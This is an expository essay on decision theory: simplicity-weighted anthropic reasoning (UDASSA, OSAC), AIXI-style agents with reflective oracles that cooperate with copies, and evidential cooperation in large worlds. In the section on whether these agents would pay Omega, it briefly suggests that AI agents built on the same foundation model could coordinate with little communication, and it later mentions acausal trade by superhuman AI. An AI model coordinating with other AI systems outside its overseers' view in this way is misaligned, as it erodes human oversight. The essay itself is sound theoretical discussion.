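Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, argues that if the weights are meant to be objective, one machine must be uniquely suitable, and that we don't even know what a justification for choosing it would look like. Dai also objects that computable structures are only a small part of mathematics. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) accepts that this is a challenge and says we shouldn't build a theory of everything on the universal distribution unless we are certain that no device could solve the halting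 problem. Dai tried replacing program length with the length of a description in set theory, which covers far more mathematics. But this requires choosing a version of set theory, and there may be things that no set theory can describe.

### Degrees of reality or degrees of care

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, and it gave the copy's world 1/32 of the weight of this one, people could still disagree about what this number measures. Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, imagines that only two universes are possible, A with a weight of 0.9 and B with a weight of 0.1. They have the same history until an experiment that gives the result "a" in A and "b" in B. Before the experiment, someone offers you an even bet of $10 on "a". By these weights, the bet is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8. But Dai says you could rationally turn it down if you cared only about what happens in B.

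Finney replied that the weights determine what you are likely to experience, so you can't ignore them. He compared someone who only cares about what happens in B to someone who bets on a 10% chance because they only care about the case where they win. The choice is rational in a sense, but it will probably turn out badly. Dai answered that evolution would weed out such people in a single universe, whereas in the example they do very well in B, just as Finney does well in A. Finney said the situation isn't symmetrical, because a higher weight means that we are more likely to encounter that world. Dai replied that this still didn't show why anyone should care about worlds in proportion to their weights, since people write wills even though they will never see the results.

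Dai ended the exchange by proposing that all possible universes exist, that none is more real than another, and that a universe's weight is simply how much you care about it.

In 2007, Dai gave an example, reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, that was meant to separate the weight of your own moments from the weights that matter for a decision. A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. You then guess whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if you are right. Across the ten possible results there are 100 versions of you, and 91 of them are in the case where the die landed on 0. If you count them equally, you should be 91% confident that it did. Yet your family gets his support in nine cases out of ten if you say "no", and in only one if you say "yes". Dai would say "no", and concludes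 that the decision should depend on the weight of the outcomes you can affect.

In the thread *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Finney replies by supposing that the scientist made 91 different people instead of 91 copies. You would find it compelling that you were probably in the larger group, but you would still say "no" for your family's sake. So the example doesn't show anything wrong with the 91%. UDASSA also may not give that figure. A commenter on the repost notes that picking out one of the copies takes about 6.5 extra bits, which would cancel the effect of their numbers and bring the probability of a 0 back to about 10%.

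Scott Garrabrant has developed the view that a world's weight is how much you care about it. Creatures might evolve in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules. Garrabrant hopes they flourish, even if nobody ever runs the program, but he would hope so less strongly if their world's rules took millions of bits to write down. On this view, it is meaningless to say that one world exists more than another. You prepare for the rain that simple laws predict because you care more about your actions in worlds where those laws hold. Your decisions are the same as if those worlds were more probable.

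It may seem unfair to care less about people because their physics is complicated. Dai has suggested avoiding this by caring equally about every infinite string of bits that could go into the computer. Simple worlds then count for more because a larger share of the strings begin with their programs. This gives the universal distribution again, but the weights still depend on which computer reads the strings.

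Carlsmith isn't persuaded that treating the weights as degrees of care makes them more acceptable. The Joe in room 10 would suffer just as much from losing an arm as the Joe in room 1. Caring 27 times more about one of them because of his room number looks like a strange kind of prejudice.

Matolcsi rejects degrees of reality ("reality fluid" in these discussions) because nobody could ever observe them. If the other side of your room had much less reality than this side, you wouldn't notice any difference when you walked across. Even if degrees of reality existed, you would still have to decide whether to care about worlds in proportion to how real they are.

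The argument for paying is weaker if weights are degrees of care rather than facts about reality. Someone who refuses to give up $100 for a world with 1/32 of this one's weight may then simply care less about that world, without getting any fact wrong. One of Dai's readers cared only about the world they were in, and concluded that they might as well update on what they had observed. Dai replied that if you expect to meet someone like Omega in future, you will want your future self to care about the other outcomes too, because that makes you better off now. That is a good reason to precommit, but it doesn't apply to someone who already knows which world they are in.

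### Boltzmann brains and Pascal's mugging

Matolcsi's 2026 sequence tests UDASSA on several puzzles, and UDASSA does well on two of them. The first concerns the distant future, when the universe may consist of particles drifting at random. Very rarely, some of them will briefly form a working brain with false memories, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. If this future lasts forever, there will be infinitely many Boltzmann brains with experiences like yours and only finitely many ordinary brains, so if all of them count equally, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

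Matolcsi first argued that UDASSA gives these brains almost no weight. An enormous number of random arrangements come and go before one matches your brain, so specifying when that happens takes roughly as many bits as there are atoms in the brain.

A commenter, Kaarel, found a much shorter description of the Boltzmann brain, which points to the ordinary you and adds "find the first copy of this in the later chaos". If the addition takes 20 bits, the Boltzmann brain has about a millionth of the ordinary you's weight, far more than Matolcsi had calculated. Matolcsi accepted the correction but replied that a millionth is still little enough to ignore, especially since you can do almost nothing for your Boltzmann copies. Kaarel remained uneasy, because someone could build a machine on which the Boltzmann brain has the shorter description, and no amount of evidence would reverse that.

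Matolcsi's preferred version, in which programs describe probability distributions, handles the puzzle differently. Some simple distributions cover so much time that they contain mostly Boltzmann brains, but nearly all of those brains experience noise. Other simple distributions cover only the first 100 billion years or so and contain ordinary observers. If you see an orderly world, nearly all your influence is on distributions of the second kind.

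The second puzzle is Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for five dollars and promises to use magic powers to create 3^^^3 happy people, a number equal to a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. You are nearly certain that he is lying. But the number takes only a few symbols to write, so a program for a world where he tells the truth needn't be very long. If each person in that world counts in full, even a weight of 2^(−1,000) leaves the expected number of happy people unmanageably large.

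Under UDASSA, the promised people would have to share their world's weight, and all the moments in all worlds have a total weight of at most 1. Suppose, for illustration, that this moment and similar moments elsewhere have a combined weight of 10^(−30). If there is also a limit to how good a moment can be, no promise can be more than about 10^30 times as important as what you do now with the five dollars. That factor is still large, but it is far smaller than 3^^^3. Smaller promises might be harder to dismiss, though Matolcsi thinks UDASSA can handle them too.

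This defence comes from weighting moments. Weighting worlds by simplicity wouldn't be enough, because as programs get longer, the number of people they can create grows much faster than their weight shrinks.

### Obelisks and printed worlds

The same weights lead UDASSA to recommend some very wasteful behaviour. Matolcsi bases two objections on examples that Ryan Greenblatt and Vivek Hebbar suggested.

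Suppose there are a million civilisations, so it takes about 20 bits to specify ours. If we build the largest golden obelisk in the universe, and "the civilisation with the largest obelisk" takes only 12 bits, then each moment of our lives takes 8 fewer bits to specify and counts for 256 times as much. Even if building the obelisk left our lives only 1% as good, their weighted value would be 2.56 times what it was before, so UDASSA implies that we should build it.

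The other civilisations can do the same calculation and will try to build larger obelisks, so we will have to enlarge ours or lose the advantage. Only one obelisk can be the largest, and the total weight is limited, so any weight one civilisation gains must come from somewhere else. Matolcsi thinks the race might do some good at first by moving weight from lifeless rocks to living planets, but civilisations would soon be taking it from each other. Most would end up with poorer lives and no more weight than they had at the start.

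This can happen even if people understand the theory correctly. The goal under UDASSA is to maximise goodness multiplied by weight, and you can raise the weight without making anyone's life better. Using another unit of gold on the obelisk is therefore worthwhile under UDASSA as long as it adds more through the weight than it takes away from people's lives. Agreements between civilisations could limit the race, but Matolcsi expects that some would break them. The obelisk is a joke, but Matolcsi believes that something about as silly would happen if civilisations took UDASSA seriously, perhaps a race to compute distant digits of pi.

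The other objection concerns worlds that exist only as text. Suppose people in our universe are unhappy that it will eventually run out of usable energy. Their mathematicians design a world with endless time and resources, and write a program for it that includes full scans of everyone's brains. The program is so long that its world has practically no weight. They can't run it because that would take forever, so they print it and cover the galaxies with copies.

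The printing gives the ideal world a short description: "generate our universe, find the most common text in it, and run that text as a program". If the last two steps take 50 bits, the ideal world now has at least 2^(−50) of our universe's weight, about one part in a quadrillion. Before the printing, that fraction might have had quadrillions of zeros. If weight is a degree of reality, people have made a world much more real by writing it down many times, a conclusion Matolcsi considers very silly.

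A reader suggested using Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which also penalises slow programs. Matolcsi doubts this would help, because the penalty seems to grow only with the logarithm of the running time. Aliens who lived when the universe was half its present age would have an advantage of about one bit over us, which we could easily offset with a bigger obelisk. A much harsher penalty would favour strange hypotheses on which the world began yesterday.

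### Choosing the weights yourself

If weights are degrees of care, you can choose not to care about obelisks. Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) bases an alternative on this, called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC). In OSAC, you choose a set of distributions over worlds and moments and decide how much of your total care each one gets. There is an upper limit on what you can achieve in each distribution.

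In a simplified example, you give 2% of your care to all points of space and time, counting later ones slightly less. Filling the whole universe with joy would get you the full 2%. An action that raises the joyful share of that distribution from 0.2% to 0.3% adds 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 to a score that can't exceed 1. If you learn that there are a hundred times as many stars as you thought, the limit is still 2%. Such limits also protect you from Pascal's mugger, since no promise can be worth more than the share of care you gave to worlds like the one he describes.

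Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of this care to worlds chosen for their mathematical simplicity, and the rest to worlds chosen for other qualities, such as drama or beauty. Simplicity seems to Matolcsi no more compelling a reason to care about a world than drama. People who find simplicity a natural basis for care have already learned from experience that simple laws work.

Matolcsi argues that these weights mostly don't lead to strange behaviour, even though they sound as if they should. You could follow a policy of getting a sword only if you see dragons. You see no dragons, and everything around you seems to obey simple laws. Your actions here could affect the most dramatic worlds only in some odd scenario, such as one where a deity in a dramatic world recruits people from plain-looking worlds like ours.

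Matolcsi gives such stories 0.1% of the remaining care, then divides by four because they are contrived. That leaves them about 0.025%, against 0.1% for the simple worlds, so they account for about 20% of your influence. Matolcsi then lowers this to 1%, because we seem to live at an unusually important time if the world is as it looks, and because it is very hard to know what a dramatic deity would want. Matolcsi admits that the numbers are made up.

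Matolcsi adds what amounts to a "no shenanigans" clause to deal with the obelisk and the printed worlds. A larger obelisk may make a civilisation easier to describe, but you don't have to care about that civilisation any more than before. The clause doesn't define precisely what counts as a trick. Matolcsi suspects that every formal definition of the weights would be open to some such trick, and doesn't think a moral theory has to be mathematically elegant.

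Without a formal prior, we can't hope for an answer that is the same for everyone. Paying $100 so that a copy gets $10,000 is still worthwhile if you give the copy's world more than 1% of the weight you give this one. But if someone else gives it only half a percent, you can no longer cite the length of a program to argue that they should give it more. In practice this is a smaller loss than it seems, because nobody could compute those lengths or agree on which machine to use. Still, people who accepted a formal prior were trying to estimate the same quantity.

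Matolcsi worries that people could adjust the weights until they give whatever answer seemed right beforehand. One of Matolcsi's own examples shows how easily that could happen. Two equally plausible theories each say there are a million worlds with different physical constants. Theory A says all of them can support life, and theory B says only one can, without saying which. If you weight the theories by how many inhabited worlds they predict, B gets odds of one in a million. Matolcsi finds that too harsh, and instead gives some care to inhabited worlds under each theory separately.

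In one version, the relevant weights are 0.5 for inhabited worlds in general, 0.05 for those under A and 0.05 for those under B. Nearly all the inhabited worlds in the general group are A's, so B's share is 0.05/0.6, or 8.3%. Matolcsi thinks this sounds about right. Doubling the two smaller weights to 0.1 would raise B's share to 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%, and the framework provides no way to determine which share is correct.

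OSAC also has an odd consequence. Suppose that in one of two quantum branches, intelligent velociraptors fill the galaxies with suffering. If humanity dies out in the other branch, every inhabited galaxy is full of suffering, but if humanity settles just as many galaxies and lives well, only half of them are. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering, and who scores outcomes by the average across inhabited places, should therefore want humanity to spread, even though this does nothing for the velociraptors' victims. Matolcsi is less comfortable with this conclusion than with any other, and accepts that averaging over all of space, instead of only the inhabited parts, would avoid it. But space is mostly empty, so we would then have hardly any effect on the average.

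Matolcsi would like to test the framework by having two people separately apply it to a puzzle it hasn't yet covered. Matolcsi expects, without much confidence, that they would reach similar conclusions if both thought hard enough.

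## Do agents that reason with a universal distribution cooperate with similar agents?

In Matolcsi's framework, each person judges how much weight to give each world. Other researchers have kept the universal distribution and tried to prove what an agent that uses it would do, including when it meets an agent like itself. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, published in 2000.

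### Why AIXI can't treat a copy as a copy

AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It gives each computable environment a starting weight under the universal distribution, shifts weight towards the environments that predict its observations well, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, compares this interaction to playing a video game, where the player and the console exchange signals but the game can't operate on the player's brain.

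AIXI models itself as outside the world it predicts. It treats its actions as inputs that carry no information about which environment it is in, so it learns about the environment only from what it observes. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it can't take its decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world containing another AIXI, either. They cover only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour is too complex for that. The standard guarantee of accurate prediction requires the true world to have some initial weight, a condition that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a "grain of truth". If this condition fails, AIXI may never learn to predict its copy.

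Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two players each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each works out the best reply to their own list. If the first player's best reply isn't on the second player's list, we can add it. But that changes the second player's predictions, and their new best reply may not be on the first player's list. We need a list that already contains the best replies of players who use it.

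Meulemans and colleagues write that Benja Fallenstein, Jan Leike and others found such a list in 2015 and 2016 by using a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that takes a program and a probability p and returns whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The program may itself consult the device.

The oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, so it can handle a program that asks about itself and then does the opposite. Suppose a program asks whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and there is no contradiction.

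With a reflective oracle, an AIXI agent can learn to predict other AIXI agents that use the same oracle. But it still treats itself as outside the world. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it can predict its twin's move perfectly, take that move as fixed, and defect.

### Putting the agent inside the world it predicts

Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, published a framework in November 2025 that removes this separation. In their framework, a hypothesis is a whole universe, meaning a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent is therefore uncertain about its own policy, as it is about everything else, and each action it takes can change its beliefs about the rest of the universe.

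When the agent considers an act a, it gives each universe λ a new weight,

w(λ given a) = w(λ) × λ(a) / ρ(a),

where λ(a) is the probability that it does a in that universe and ρ(a) is the weighted average of this probability over all universes. It then predicts what will happen using the new weights, and chooses the act with the best prediction. This is evidential decision theory (EDT) with a precise set of hypotheses.

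An example adapted from the paper shows the effect. The agent thinks two universes are equally likely. In the friendly one, it and the other player each cooperate with probability 90%, and in the unfriendly one, each cooperates with probability 10%. Within each universe, the two choices are independent. If the agent considers cooperating, the probability it assigns to the friendly universe rises to 90%, so it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If it considers defecting, that probability is 18%.

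With the payoffs used earlier for the twin prisoner's dilemma (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), cooperating is worth 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 and defecting is worth 3 × 0.18 + 0.82 = 1.36, so the agent cooperates. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its surroundings would put the other player's chance of cooperating at 50% whatever it did itself. It would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, so it would defect.

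This also offers a way around the problem that functional decision theory (FDT) has with outputs that a deterministic program can't give. The agent is uncertain which program it is, so it can ask what the universe is probably like if it is a program that cooperates. This requires the agent to give every finite history a nonzero probability, because it couldn't work out what to expect from an act it was sure it wouldn't take.

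The agent still needs a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues provide it in two ways. They extend reflective oracles to whole universes, and they introduce the reflective universal inductor, a universal mixture of programs that can all consult an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. An agent can ask the oracle whether the probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds one half, then, depending on the answer, whether it exceeds one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten such questions narrow the probability to within about a thousandth. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists for every suitable prior, although it may not be unique.

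The two constructions have different drawbacks. When a program might run forever without producing an output, a reflective oracle arbitrarily assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1, which distorts the mixture. The inductor leaves that probability out, as Solomonoff's original method does. But agents using the inductor must all share one prior, and they can query it only a limited number of times before each action, so they can't plan over an infinite future.

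If the agent initially gives the true universe weight w, its total expected prediction loss over its whole life is at most −log₂ w bits. In a universe with a 500-bit program, the agent's expected loss is therefore at most about 500 bits, no matter how many other agents there are or how much they learn.

### Why similar agents make a universe simpler

An agent like this cooperates with its twin only if its prior links its own policy to the rest of the universe. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between a policy π and an environment ν, which may contain other agents, by

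S = log [ w(π and ν together) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ].

S is zero if the prior treats the policy and the environment as independent. Under the universal distribution, S is roughly the number of bits saved by describing them together. Suppose a policy needs 1,000 bits and its environment needs 1,100, most of which describe another agent. Separate descriptions take 2,100 bits. But if the other agent is a copy, a single program can use the same 1,000 bits twice and may need only about 1,110 bits in all, saving about 990.

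The average of S over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this average is always positive under the universal distribution and that there are pairs with arbitrarily large S. The proof works for every choice of universal computer, which is reassuring because most conclusions drawn from the universal distribution can change with that choice.

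However, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will cooperate. It guarantees that strongly linked pairs exist, but doesn't determine how much weight they have in any particular game. Linked players also don't have to act alike. A player who runs your program and then does the opposite also takes few extra bits to describe, and your cooperation would be evidence that this player will defect. Meulemans and colleagues also note that a prior can link policies and environments strongly and still make exactly the same predictions as one that treats them as independent. In that case, the agent's best policy is the same under both priors.

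### Equilibria for agents that resemble each other

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best reply to the others' policies, assuming the others wouldn't change theirs if the player did. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues drop that assumption, which leads to two new kinds of equilibrium.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including any link it sees between its choice and other agents'. Those beliefs must also match what happens. Take twins who each think that both will cooperate with probability 99% and both will defect with probability 1%. Each expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate. As the 1% shrinks to zero, their beliefs come to match what happens exactly, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.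 But neither twin ever defects, so neither tests its belief that the other would defect too.

In an embedded equilibrium, the agents share a rule for working out what would happen if one of them acted differently. The rule might reflect that they are relatives, or that a designer gave them the same program. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria involve behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces.

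Mutual defection can be an equilibrium of either kind. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under a rule that treats the players as independent. Mutual defection can even be an equilibrium under the same rule as mutual cooperation. Say the rule gives these probabilities to the four possible results:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 10% | 15% |
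| You defect | 15% | 60% |

If both players are cooperating, each gets 2. A player who considers defecting expects the other to defect too with probability 60/75, or 80%, so defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, and both keep cooperating. If both are defecting, each gets 1. A player who considers cooperating expects the other to cooperate too with probability 10/25, or 40%, so cooperating is worth only 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and both keep defecting.

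The main convergence theorem applies to agents that play the same game forever, see every move and know their own payoffs. They must also give the true universe a nonzero prior weight, never rule out any finite history, and always choose the act that is best by their own beliefs. Then, for any margin of error, from some point on they will very probably be playing a subjective embedded equilibrium to within that margin. If they also share the same prior over universes, their behaviour comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach.

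A version of the theorem still holds in more general settings, where agents may not see everything or know how rewards work. But the resulting equilibrium may constrain their behaviour very little, because Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic behaviour can be a subjective equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs. For example, an agent might be convinced that any change in its policy would be disastrous, so it never tries one and never finds out that it is wrong.

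Treating actions as evidence could make this worse. The agent may avoid a harmless act because the act would be a sign that the agent lives in a bad universe, as in the smoking lesion objection to EDT.

### When do the twins cooperate?

Meulemans and colleagues analyze a case where two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing that they are identical. Each cares only about the current round, so it has no reason to build a reputation or fear retaliation. Each starts by assigning probability α to the other player having exactly the same policy as itself, and the remaining probability to the other player's policy being a separate random draw from the same pool as its own.

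Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would have produced the moves so far. If the players are copies, one draw has to fit those moves, and if they are independent, two draws have to. After a series of matching moves, the probability that the other player is a copy is therefore

α / (α + (1 − α) × m).

With these payoffs, each agent cooperates whenever this probability is above one half. This agrees with the earlier result that cooperating with a near-copy is better than defecting if the other player matches your choice more than 75% of the time. If you have an even chance of facing a copy or an independent player who matches you half the time, the overall chance of a match is exactly 75%.

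For illustration, let 10% of the pool consist of policies that defect for as long as the other player does, and let half of the remaining policies drop out after each round of mutual defection:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability of a copy if α is 30% | Probability of a copy if α is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 5% |
| 1 | 55% | 44% | 9% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 57% | 14% |

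Here, agents eventually cooperate if their starting probability is above about 9%, and they cooperate immediately if it is above 50%. For example, agents that start at 30% defect twice and cooperate from the third round on, while agents that start at 5% never get above about 34%, so they defect forever. Lasting cooperation and lasting defection both satisfy the convergence theorem, so which one the twins end up with depends on their prior.

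Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity supports a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But this argument leaves out simple opponents. If the agent takes 1,000 bits, adding a copy might take 10 more, and adding a player who always defects might take only 8. The simple defector would have four times the copy's weight. Mutual defection fits both hypotheses equally well, so an agent that considered only these two would keep assigning the copy a probability of 20% and never cooperate. Which hypothesis takes fewer bits depends on the choice of machine, even though the theorem about mutual information doesn't.

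An agent that places itself outside the world can also cooperate, but only because of a false belief. If it gives enough weight to an environment in which the other player automatically copies its moves, it will think that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. Two such agents can cooperate forever without discovering their error. Meulemans and colleagues think it is harder to justify a high starting weight for this hypothesis than for the hypothesis that the players are alike.

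### Wyeth's agent and the problem of self-trust

In July 2025, Wyeth had described a similar agent, self-reflective AIXI, which also uses a reflective oracle and predicts its own actions and observations as one sequence. It plans only one step ahead and relies on its predictions of its own behaviour for later steps.

This helps with hardware faults. For example, a robot cleaning up a nuclear site might misbehave in some rooms because radiation there flips bits in its memory. Ordinary AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, because each time it would plan to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it tends to misbehave there and stay out.

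The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself when it should. In one of Wyeth's examples, an agent that swims very well wants to reach another island. It would get there easily if it jumped in, but it isn't sure it would swim rather than let itself sink. So it stays on the shore and never learns that it would have swum.

Wyeth's main theorem was meant to show that enough self-trust solves this, because an agent that gave nearly all its weight to the true environment and its actual policy would do almost as well as possible. An editing note on the post now calls the theorem "currently broken", because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't normally take. A "cooperative" kind of oracle might repair the proof, but Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

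Meulemans and colleagues later proved that, for any fixed number of planning steps, some universal computer and environment exist for which an agent of this type never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. The agents in their positive results either plan over an infinite future or plan further ahead as time passes.

The broken theorem concerns how well a single agent acts, so the failure doesn't affect the results about twins. Wyeth expected self-reflective AIXI to behave differently in games against copies of itself, but hadn't yet studied those games.

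Wyeth also argues that an agent with a reflective oracle gets the same probabilities, up to a constant factor, whether it predicts its actions and observations jointly or separately. If so, predicting them jointly mostly adds an initial bias, and an agent without that bias could approximately learn that it is part of the world. But the constant factor can be large, and an agent that meets its copy only once has no time to learn this.

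### Why these agents wouldn't pay Omega

No real agent could follow these theories exactly, because the agents in them are uncomputable and need an oracle. They must all consult the same oracle to predict one another, so part of their agreement is built in. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that AI agents built on the same foundation model might use their similarity to coordinate with little communication. But they expect any practical approximation to lack a grain of truth, and they don't know how much of the benefit would remain.

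Even the ideal agents would refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, as other agents that follow EDT do. Once they learn that the coin landed tails, they stop considering the universes where it landed heads. An agent that updates on what it sees can still cooperate with a twin, because it doesn't yet know what the twin will do.

The twins also cooperate for selfish reasons. An agent like this would give up $100 to help a copy in another universe only if paying was evidence that a similar agent was paying to help it, or if its own reward depended on what happens to the copy.

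## Can this kind of cooperation reach agents with different values?

Agents that cooperate because they reason alike can have quite different goals. So if you choose to help someone whose goals you don't share, that may be evidence that others who reason like you are choosing to help with yours.

In 2017, Oesterheld developed this into a general argument and called it multiverse-wide superrationality. It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), according to *Overview*, a list of work on the subject from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). ECL isn't one of CLR's current research priorities.

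### Two civilisations that never meet

If the universe is as large as the argument assumes, some civilisations we can never contact will think about problems like the twin prisoner's dilemma much as we do. Many of them will want different things from us, because a decision theory doesn't determine an agent's goals. Suppose we and they care about what happens in each other's parts of the universe, and each side can sometimes do a lot for the other's goals while barely setting back its own. If we take such opportunities, we gain evidence that civilisations that reason like us are taking theirs. By our own standards, the universe then goes better than if everyone had pursued only their own goals.

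Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it is left. Someone elsewhere cares mainly about art and lives surrounded by it, along with wars, loneliness and other miseries that nobody has bothered to relieve. Further work on their own causes would achieve little, but a small effort on each other's would achieve a lot. Let these be two civilisations, and say that each can give up 1 unit of its own good to provide 3 units of the other's. The effects on your own good are:

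| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | +2 | −1 |
| You keep | +3 | 0 |

Keeping is better by 1 unit whatever the other civilisation does, so a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) keeps. If the two are certain to choose alike, a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) gives, because each gets +2 if both give and 0 if both keep. If they might choose differently, the EDT follower gives only if doing so raises the probability that the other gives by more than 1/3, because each giver gives up 1 unit for a better chance of receiving 3. That means a match rate above two-thirds, by the same reasoning as for near-copies in the prisoner's dilemma.

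You can benefit from this kind of cooperation even if the civilisation you help can't help you. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If all three choose alike and help, each gives up 1 unit and receives 3. Oesterheld therefore recommends helping agents who could never help us, as long as they cooperate in this way themselves. We can leave out agents who don't, since cooperators lose nothing if others adopt the same rule. But looking for excuses to exclude anyone else would be evidence that others were doing the same to us.

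### Weak correlations and large numbers

A match rate of two-thirds is a lot to expect from creatures who evolved separately. Even humans often disagree about such games. When Hofstadter tried one on 20 friends and colleagues, hoping most would cooperate, 14 defected.

Oesterheld replies that weak correlations are enough if there are many civilisations, as in the Evidentialist's Wager. Suppose our choice correlates with only a billion of them, and our giving makes each one percentage point more likely to give. We can then expect 10 million more to give if we do.

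Some of those 10 million share our values, though, and are giving up the same good as we are. If half of the billion share our values, our choice is correlated with 5 million gifts of 3 units to our cause and 5 million sacrifices of 1 unit from it. The net gain is 10 million units, so the 1 unit we give up ourselves hardly matters. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) builds a formal model in which the same comparison determines whether cooperation is worthwhile. With these numbers, it is worthwhile if more than a quarter of the correlated civilisations have the other set of values.

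Large numbers don't help if the correlations are lopsided. Suppose our choice shifts civilisations that share our values by five percentage points and the others by only one. If we gave, we could then expect 25 million units of sacrifice and only 15 million units of gifts, so we should keep our unit. This could easily happen if minds like ours tend to have values like ours. Oesterheld doubts the tendency is that strong, since people with very different values can use the same decision theory, but he has no way of measuring it.

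Having many value systems need not mean that each gets almost no help. Suppose a thousand civilisations each care about a different good, and each gives up 1 unit of its own good to provide 3 units to a recipient chosen at random. Your chance of receiving any given gift is 1 in 1,000, but there are a thousand gifts, so you can expect to receive 3 units. This calculation, adapted from Oesterheld, assumes that everyone decides alike. If your giving made each of the others only one percentage point more likely to give, you would give up 1 unit for an expected gain of 0.03.

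Weak correlations therefore add up only if many civilisations share each value system. Suppose a billion civilisations split evenly among the value systems, and each gives to one of the others at random. A one-point correlation is then enough if more than about 50 civilisations share each value system. Treutlein warns that if there are about as many value systems as agents, the situation may be more like a game with only a few players.

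Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do. This can't be the general pattern, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C match. Oesterheld shows that among n agents, the average covariance between two agents' choices (how much they tend to match) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). With a thousand agents, the positive limit is 999 times as large as the negative one.

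It is harder to say what your choice is evidence of when the other agent is in a different situation. To predict what it will do, you have to work out how it will reason about you, while it tries to do the same. Treutlein admits that you therefore can't settle your beliefs about the other agent before you choose, and that committing to a response may change what you should believe. This is the difficulty behind commitment races. It also blurs the line between ECL and acausal trade, in which agents reach an agreement by predicting or simulating one another in detail. Treutlein thinks that humans might manage ECL, but that acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

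### How much should each set of values count?

In the example, both civilisations face the same trade, so it is obvious what cooperating means. When their opportunities differ, each needs a rule for deciding when somebody else's good is worth the cost. Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum,

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where u₁ measures how good an outcome is by cooperator 1's values, λ₁ is the weight of those values, and so on. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports this form. Suppose that whenever every cooperator likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. The compromise must then be equivalent to a weighted sum.

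Everyone has to use the same weights to get all the available gains from cooperation. Suppose two civilisations each count a unit of their own good as worth two of the other's, and each can give up 1 unit of its own good to provide 1.5 units of the other's. Both refuse, although each would be half a unit better off if both accepted. Treutlein proves that, under some technical conditions, agents who use different weights always miss some gains like this.

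But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by 100 doesn't change their preferences, so adding up different people's utilities is meaningless until you put them on a common scale. You could set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire would then have to spend half their money on a beggar's wishes and get very little back, so the millionaire would have no reason to join.

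You could instead scale the utilities so that each agent's vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes. Treutlein gives an example where this fails too. Player 1 can give up 1 unit to save player 2 from losing 3, while player 2's only alternative would hurt them both. The rule requires player 1 to give up the unit, leaving player 1 worse off than with no deal.

Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which is the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains, among those that leave nobody worse off than without a deal. Suppose one plan gives two players gains of 4 and 1, and another gives them 3 and 2. Both sums are 5, but the products are 4 and 6, so the players should choose the second plan. Multiplying one player's utilities by 100 would multiply both products by 100 and leave the choice the same.

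This still requires a baseline for what happens without a deal, which is unclear because nobody negotiates in ECL. Everyone might pursue their own values, or everyone might do whatever would improve their bargaining position, including making threats. A group of cooperators might also do better by leaving the rest out.

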